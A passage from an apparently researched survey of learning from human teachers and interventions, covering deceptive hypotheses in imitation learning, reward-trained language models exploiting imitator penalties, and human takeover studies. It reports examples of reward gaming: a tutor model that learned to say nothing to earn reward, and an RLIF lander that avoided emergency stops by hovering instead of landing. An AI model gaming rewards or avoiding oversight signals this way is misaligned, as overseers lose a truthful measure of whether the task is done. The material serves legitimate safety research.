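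The respondent from the paper's side argued that almost all wrong hypotheses fail early and in large numbers. A single paragraph of text would probably eliminate half of those that started out more probable than the truth. The number of queries in this phase grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. After that, the outcome depends on how probable the remaining deceptive hypotheses are compared with the truth. The respondent guessed that they are less probable, since a deceptive program has to compute the right answer and also decide when to depart from it. The commenter disagreed, because the shortest program that predicts a person might not be an honest model of one. If deceptive programs were 100 bits shorter, there could be 2¹⁰⁰ of them for each true one.

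Another commenter sketched a rule that resembles Sayedi and colleagues' method for the bar owner who may be wrong once. Suppose the deceptive hypotheses have a total prior of at most p, and the truth has a prior of at least q. The agent answers a yes-or-no question without help if all remaining hypotheses agree, or if one side outweighs the other by more than p, because the deceptive hypotheses then can't have decided the outcome. Otherwise it asks the teacher. This takes roughly log(1/p) + p/q queries. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.0001, that is about 100 queries instead of 10,000. The sketch assumes that the teacher never acts at random and that the agent is safe whenever it follows the non-deceptive hypotheses. It also requires somebody to know p and q. Cohen and colleagues' 2022 paper has the same difficulty with α, which should be well below the true teacher's prior, and offers no general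 method for estimating that prior.

The dispute about deceptive hypotheses has continued. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) answers six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, and concludes that it probably would not.

### Too many hypotheses to compute

Nobody can run these agents with a realistic list of hypotheses. Updating the posterior requires computing every hypothesis's predictions, and the pessimist also has to plan in many worlds at once. Kosoy's finite list avoids infinite sums, but a list that describes a real workplace would still be enormous. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is tractable only for very simple classes of worlds, and hope that better methods of approximate Bayesian reasoning will make cautious versions practical too.

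Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that the choice of approximation matters. Developers of language models often train a model for reward while penalizing it for straying from a base model that imitates people. The penalty measures how much evidence an observer would gather that the trained model, rather than the base model, produced the words. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its hypotheses instead of taking the minimum. In an unfamiliar situation it can't rule out much, so it gives some probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take. An agent trained for reward can exploit this while incurring only a small penalty. Cohen and colleagues prove that near-optimal policies can stay close to such an imitator, no matter how careful the people were.

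In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, a language model played a tutor and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. With a total penalty budget of 20, it learned to say nothing, because the student's empty replies counted as neutral. With a budget of 10, it did this only some of the time. A budget of 10 is enough to allow a behaviour that the base model shows about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real tutors respond with repeated silence even that often. When a language model compared transcripts, it rated the base model above the agent with a budget of 20 in 89% of cases.

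The 2022 imitator would close this gap. In the example with two doors, suppose the teacher goes left 90% of the time. After two lefts, the average of the hypotheses gives the right-hand door a probability of 0.17, which is too high, while the minimum gives the correct 0.10. As long as the true hypothesis is on the shortlist, the minimum never exceeds the teacher's probability. An agent that stays within a budget of this imitator therefore stays within the same budget of the teacher. It can still pursue rewards within that budget, so it may do better than the teacher. When the budget leaves it no acceptable action, it asks for help.

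Cohen and colleagues couldn't test this, because approximating such an imitator is an open problem. One possibility is to train several models and take the lowest probability that any of them gives. They are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the plausible hypotheses.

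## Do human teachers intervene the way the theory assumes?

The mistake bounds assume that the teacher steps in when the agent's policy is worse than the teacher's own by more than the margin, and then demonstrates something better. A simulated teacher can follow this rule exactly because it can calculate the values of both policies, but a person watching a robot has to judge from what they see. Recent studies of takeovers give some idea of how far people depart from the rule, and simulations show how such departures affect the agents being taught.

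### People react to stalls

Teegavarapu and colleagues recruited eight people who had operated robots remotely before. Each person supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three pick-and-place tasks, and could take control at any time with a 3D mouse. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, including about 40,000 under human control.

The researchers also trained a strong policy for each task and used its value function, V*, as a yardstick. V*(s) is the reward to expect if the strong policy continues from state s. If people reacted to single bad actions, the robot's actions just before a takeover should compare worse with the best available action than its actions at other times. In fact, the two groups looked almost the same. The difference was in the progress over the previous k steps,

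V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}),

which was lower before takeovers for every participant. People stepped in after the robot had stopped getting closer to its goal or had started to move away from it.

The contrast may be less sharp than it looks. With a discount factor of 0.99, one wasted step lowers the value by only about 1%, so this measure can hardly distinguish a single poor action from a good one, even if many poor actions together cause a clear failure. Also, according to the study, participants intervened when the robot seemed unsuccessful or made too little progress. If their instructions gave those criteria, the finding partly reflects the instructions.

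*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports a user study in which participants supervised a robot exploring an area. Novices waited to intervene until they saw clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping or failing to progress. One experienced participant intervened because the robot's route was inefficient, and another gave the robot a certain amount of time to recover on its own.

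However, an agent can do worse than its teacher without stalling. The delivery robot that walks around the frozen pond makes steady progress every morning, so a supervisor who watches for stalls would leave it alone, even if they would have crossed the ice themselves and earned more reward.

### Corrections are often poor

Teegavarapu and colleagues graded the corrections by dividing the number of steps to the goal after a given action by the number after the best action in the same state, so a perfect action scores 1. The average was 3.16 for actions during takeovers and 1.91 for complete human demonstrations. Part of the inefficiency probably comes from the difficulty of steering a robot arm with a mouse, since people were well short of perfect even when they did the whole task.

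In 83% of takeovers, the person made slower progress than the strong policy would have, and in 30% they moved the robot further from its goal. The human's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

The trained robots also chose different actions from their supervisors. Robots and supervisors both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time, so the researchers attribute much of the difference to strategy. If a person grasps an object from the right and the robot has learned to grasp it from the left, copying the correction may interfere with what the robot has learned.

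### A simulated supervisor

Researchers usually test learning methods on simulated supervisors because experiments with people are slow. Teegavarapu and co-authors built a simulated supervisor from their data. It takes over with probability α if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}), the change in value over the last k steps, is below a threshold δ, and with probability β otherwise. The fitted values are k = 9, δ = −0.158, α = 0.60 and β = 0.38. Since V* runs from 0 to 1 in these tasks, this δ corresponds to a clear fall in value rather than a pause. The supervisor is only about 1.6 times as likely to take over after such a fall as at other times.

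They tested the model on human data that they had not used to fit it.

| Simulated supervisor | Share of predicted takeovers that happened | Share of real takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |
| Reacts to single bad actions | 11% | 45% |
| Reacts to lack of progress | 17.5% | 61% |

The progress-based model is the best of the three, but more than four in five of the takeovers it predicts don't happen. It did better when tested on its main purpose, predicting which learning methods will work with people. Four participants supervised six methods on two tasks, and the researchers ranked the methods by their final success rates. Of the three models, only the progress-based one produced exactly the same ranking. A random ordering would match with probability 1 in 720, so the match is unlikely to be luck. But this is a single ranking from four people, and two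 of the six methods were versions of the researchers' own.

### A bonus that must not spread

That method, Q-OIL, treats a correction as a hint about where to explore. The agent receives a reward for completing the task and a small bonus for each step under human control. The bonus makes the agent more likely to try similar actions later, and the agent then judges those actions by the task reward.

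A bonus for a takeover would teach the robot that getting stuck is valuable, because help follows. In reinforcement learning, the value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The bonus therefore raises the value of the state where the takeover began, and then the value of the actions that led there.

Q-OIL prevents this with two critics, which are learned estimates of the total reward that follows an action. The task critic learns from the task's rewards alone. The optimistic critic adds the bonus to the current reward, but takes the value of the next state from the task critic:

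Q_opt(s, a) ← task reward + bonus + γ × Q_task(s′, a′).

If the robot drops a pen and a person takes over on the next step, a bonus of 0.1 with γ = 0.99 could add up to 0.099 to the value of dropping the pen when there is a single critic, but adds nothing to it when there are two. In the simulated tasks, the version with one critic got worse as the bonus grew, while Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. The bonus also fades without adjustment as the agent improves, because takeovers make up a shrinking share of the data.

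Q-OIL learned faster than the other methods with both the progress-based supervisor and the four participants. On a real robot arm with one supervisor, its success rates on three tasks were 10% to 50% higher than the alternatives', and it required almost 30% less human effort. Another experiment, on a two-armed robot, compared it with the strongest alternative on two harder tasks.

| Task | Complete successes, Q-OIL | Alternative | Training steps under human control, Q-OIL | Alternative |
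|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in the side pocket of a bag | 50% | 0% | 18.1% | 25.2% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | 70% | 30% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

The bag results come from 30 test episodes, but the coffee results come from only ten, so the difference there is seven successes against three. When the simulated supervisor gave perfect corrections, methods that simply copy the corrections were competitive. Q-OIL shows that an agent can learn from imperfect people, but it gives no bound on how many takeovers the agent will need.

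### Help that comes too late

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) describe a robot that drifts off its path towards a tree. If the supervisor takes over just before the collision, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. Their own human supervisors were often late. Some didn't react in time, some waited to see whether the agent would recover, and some took control when a crash was already unavoidable.

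The researchers measured the effect with HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the expert takes over and the agent copies the corrections. The agent controlled a simulated humanoid, which is too difficult for people to steer, so a program acted as the expert. With equal amounts of expert data, the agent's reward was 4,165 when the takeovers came early, 3,714 with an average delay and 3,343 with a long one.

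In their remedy, the supervisor rates each takeover afterwards on a four-point scale, from a response to a minor mistake to one that came too late to prevent the end of the run. The agent then learns from these ratings how bad its actions are. It assumes that a stretch of driving that made a supervisor take over was worse than one that an equally tolerant or stricter supervisor let pass. On a simulated motorway with human supervisors, 34% of this agent's runs ended in a collision or off the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' ratings with rough preset labels, this agent's figure rose to 58%.

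Corrections alone may not be enough for an agent to learn when it needs help. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) trained one detector on states during human corrections and another on states just before them. In ten runs in which the robot acted alone, the first detector never raised an alarm, while the second raised one in every run.

Teachers can also hold back deliberately. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) recommends that the operator guide the robot completely for the first three to five episodes. After that, if the robot strays badly, the operator lets it explore until the episode ends, and gives another full demonstration only after five failures in a row. This is closer to the 2010 protocol than to ordinary takeovers, but according to the paper, people can't follow the procedure strictly.

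### Learning only from the fact of a takeover

An agent can ignore what the supervisor does and learn only from the fact that they stepped in. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a reward of −1 to the action just before a takeover and 0 to every other action. The agent then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to learn to avoid takeovers. The idea is that people can often recognise a mistake they can't correct well.

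Their guarantee separates the person's judgement from their skill. The person decides when to step in by the standard of a reference policy, which may be much better than the policy they can carry out. If V_best is the value of the best policy, the agent's shortfall satisfies

V_best − V(agent) ≤ min(V_best − V_reference, V_best − V_teacher) + δε/(1 − γ),

where δ is the loss the person tolerates before stepping in and ε measures how often the agent's actions differ from those of the two policies. A clumsy teacher with good judgement is therefore enough.

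The guarantee assumes that the teacher is likely to take over when the agent's action is worse than the teacher's by more than δ, and unlikely to otherwise. In a simulated walking task, the teacher scored about 20 on a scale where 100 is expert level. With this teacher, RLIF reached 103 and HG-DAgger reached 12. When takeovers were random, RLIF reached only 19, so nearly all the useful information came from when the teacher chose to take over.

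A human operator also taught a real robot arm, in about 20 minutes, to insert a peg without failures. But RLIF failed to learn within the time allowed when the four participants in the Q-OIL study taught it. The simulated supervisors used by Luo et al. reacted to single bad actions, a pattern that the human data contradict.

### The lander that never lands

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), the supervisor can only press an emergency stop, which ends the run without giving the agent a demonstration. In one experiment, a simulated spacecraft has to land, and the supervisor stops it if it descends too fast near the ground. The RLIF agent learned to avoid these stops by staying away from the ground, so it satisfied its reward without ever landing.

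The researchers explain this with geometry. They describe a policy by the share of time it spends on each combination of state and action, giving less weight to later steps. Each possible list of shares is a point in a solid with flat sides. A policy's takeover rate is a weighted sum of its shares, so it behaves like the height of its point. The lowest points of a box lying flat on a table form its whole bottom face, but a box standing on one corner has only one lowest point. Similarly, avoiding takeovers may leave a large set of policies or just one.

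A supervisor who stops every action that differs from the best policy rules out all other policies, while one who stops a single bad action in one state rules out almost none. How informative the takeovers are is measured by the largest difference in true reward between two policies with the lowest possible takeover rate, and a smaller difference means more informative takeovers. Suppose landing earns 1 and hovering earns 0. If the supervisor only stops fast descents, the difference is 1, because a lander can avoid takeovers by hovering and still earn 0. If the supervisor also stops a lander that hovers for too long, only landing avoids takeovers and the difference is 0.

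When the difference is at most ε, every policy with the lowest takeover rate is within ε of the best such policy. The best of these policies may not be the best overall, because the supervisor may also object to good behaviour. When several policies remain, no rule for choosing among them works for every possible reward, so the agent needs information from another source.

### Staying close to an earlier policy

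RIFT, the researchers' method, gets this information from a prior policy, such as one copied from demonstrations. It looks for the policy that minimises

takeover rate + ω × distance from the prior policy,

where ω is a small number. Among policies that avoid takeovers about equally well, it therefore prefers one that acts like the prior. If the prior usually tries to land, RIFT has a reason to land gently instead of hovering. RLIF instead favours varied actions, which says nothing about the task.

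The researchers prove that the new policy has no more takeovers than the prior, and fewer unless the prior already had the fewest possible. The new policy has the lowest total of takeover rate and distance from the prior. Suppose the prior has a takeover rate of 0.10. Its distance from itself is zero, so its total is 0.10. The new policy's total is therefore at most 0.10, and because distance can't be negative, its takeover rate is at most 0.10 too.

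The true reward doesn't appear in this argument, so the theorem would still hold if a policy that lands in most runs and crashes in the rest were replaced by one that hovers. The link to the prior makes this less likely, but only if the prior contains useful information about the task. When the researchers built a prior from the takeover signal alone, it succeeded in nearly half its runs, and RIFT hardly changed that rate.

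In most experiments the prior was informative, and RIFT did much better than RLIF. The table shows how often the lander succeeded when the emergency stop came a fixed number of steps late.

| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 20 | 35% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

RIFT also succeeded in 95% of runs, compared with RLIF's 20%, when the supervisor missed 99% of the occasions when it should have stopped a run. False alarms did more harm, since each one ends a run and the learner never sees what would have come later. When 99% of normal runs contained a false alarm, RIFT's success rate fell to 61%, about the same as RLIF's 59%. All the supervisors in these experiments were programs, so the results don't show how well RIFT would work with people.

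### Where the proofs need a better teacher

The 2010 proof by Walsh and colleagues divides episodes into explore, exploit and explain using only the values of policies, so the division holds whatever the teacher does. The proof relies on the teacher in explain episodes, when the agent's own run may contain nothing new.

If the teacher stays silent in these episodes, the agent can fall short in the same way forever.

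A teacher who takes over too late in an episode causes a different problem. The proof requires a trace from the start state s₀, but a takeover begins in whatever state the agent has reached. The proof's inequalities apply from that later state only if the teacher can still do better than the agent by more than ε. If a crash is already unavoidable when a driver grabs the wheel, the driver can't do that much better, and the takeover may contain nothing that the model predicts wrongly. Even a successful rescue mostly shows how to get back to the road, so the model may still be wrong about the place where the car first drifted.

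Takeovers can also weaken the explore case. If a supervisor stops the agent just before it reaches a state where its model is wrong, the agent doesn't get the data that the proof relies on, and it may make the same plan in the next episode. Taking over is usually still worthwhile for a helicopter, but the original bound on failures no longer applies.

Poor corrections don't introduce errors into the model, but an explain episode is only guaranteed to provide new data if the demonstrated policy beats the agent's by more than ε. Suppose a person would score 10 with a careful demonstration, but their corrections during takeovers would score only 8. With ε = 1, an agent that scores 8.5 is more than ε below the person's best, yet its model can already be accurate for both its own policy and the corrections, so the corrections may add no new data. The theorem still holds if the corrections count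 as the teacher's policy, but it then guarantees a score of only 7 (8 − ε).

Under the 2011 rule of Walsh and colleagues, the agent reports the value it expects, so the teacher does not have to judge the agent's performance. The teacher still has to know the value of their own policy, V_T. With ε = 1 and k = 4, the teacher gives a trace if the reported value is below V_T − 0.75.

- A teacher worth 10 who believes they are worth 8 uses a threshold of 7.25. An agent that correctly reports 7.5 gets no trace and stays 2.5 below the teacher. The proof fails where it says that an agent in an explain episode will definitely get a trace.
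- A teacher worth 8 who believes they are worth 10 uses a threshold of 9.25. An agent that correctly reports 9 keeps getting traces, although it is already better than the teacher. The proof fails where it says that every trace exposes an undervalued policy, so the number of traces no longer has a limit.

A person who watches for stalls would also interrupt an agent that is exploring, since exploration often looks like a lack of progress. Such interruptions are also a problem for the variant without reports, which relies on long periods in which the teacher only watches. If the teacher takes over during some of those periods, the average reward no longer measures the agent's own policy.

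### Why takeovers may stop too early

Supervisors step in less often both because the agent improves and because they get used to it. Zhu and colleagues expect people to trust a better agent to recover from small errors, so they raised the supervisors' target tolerance during training to imitate this. Suppose an agent does worse than its teacher in 40 of 100 runs, and the supervisor steps in during 30 of those 40. Later, the agent does worse in 30 of 100 runs, and the supervisor steps in during only six of those. Takeovers have fallen by 80%, but the runs in which the agent does worse have fallen by only 25%.

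Even a tireless supervisor can't detect a shortfall that their rule for stepping in doesn't cover. In the lander experiments, Pronovost and colleagues found that RLIF and RIFT both learned to avoid takeovers. The researchers saw the difference between them when they ran the agents without a supervisor and counted the landings. Abbeel and Ng's 2005 loop ends with a test of this kind.
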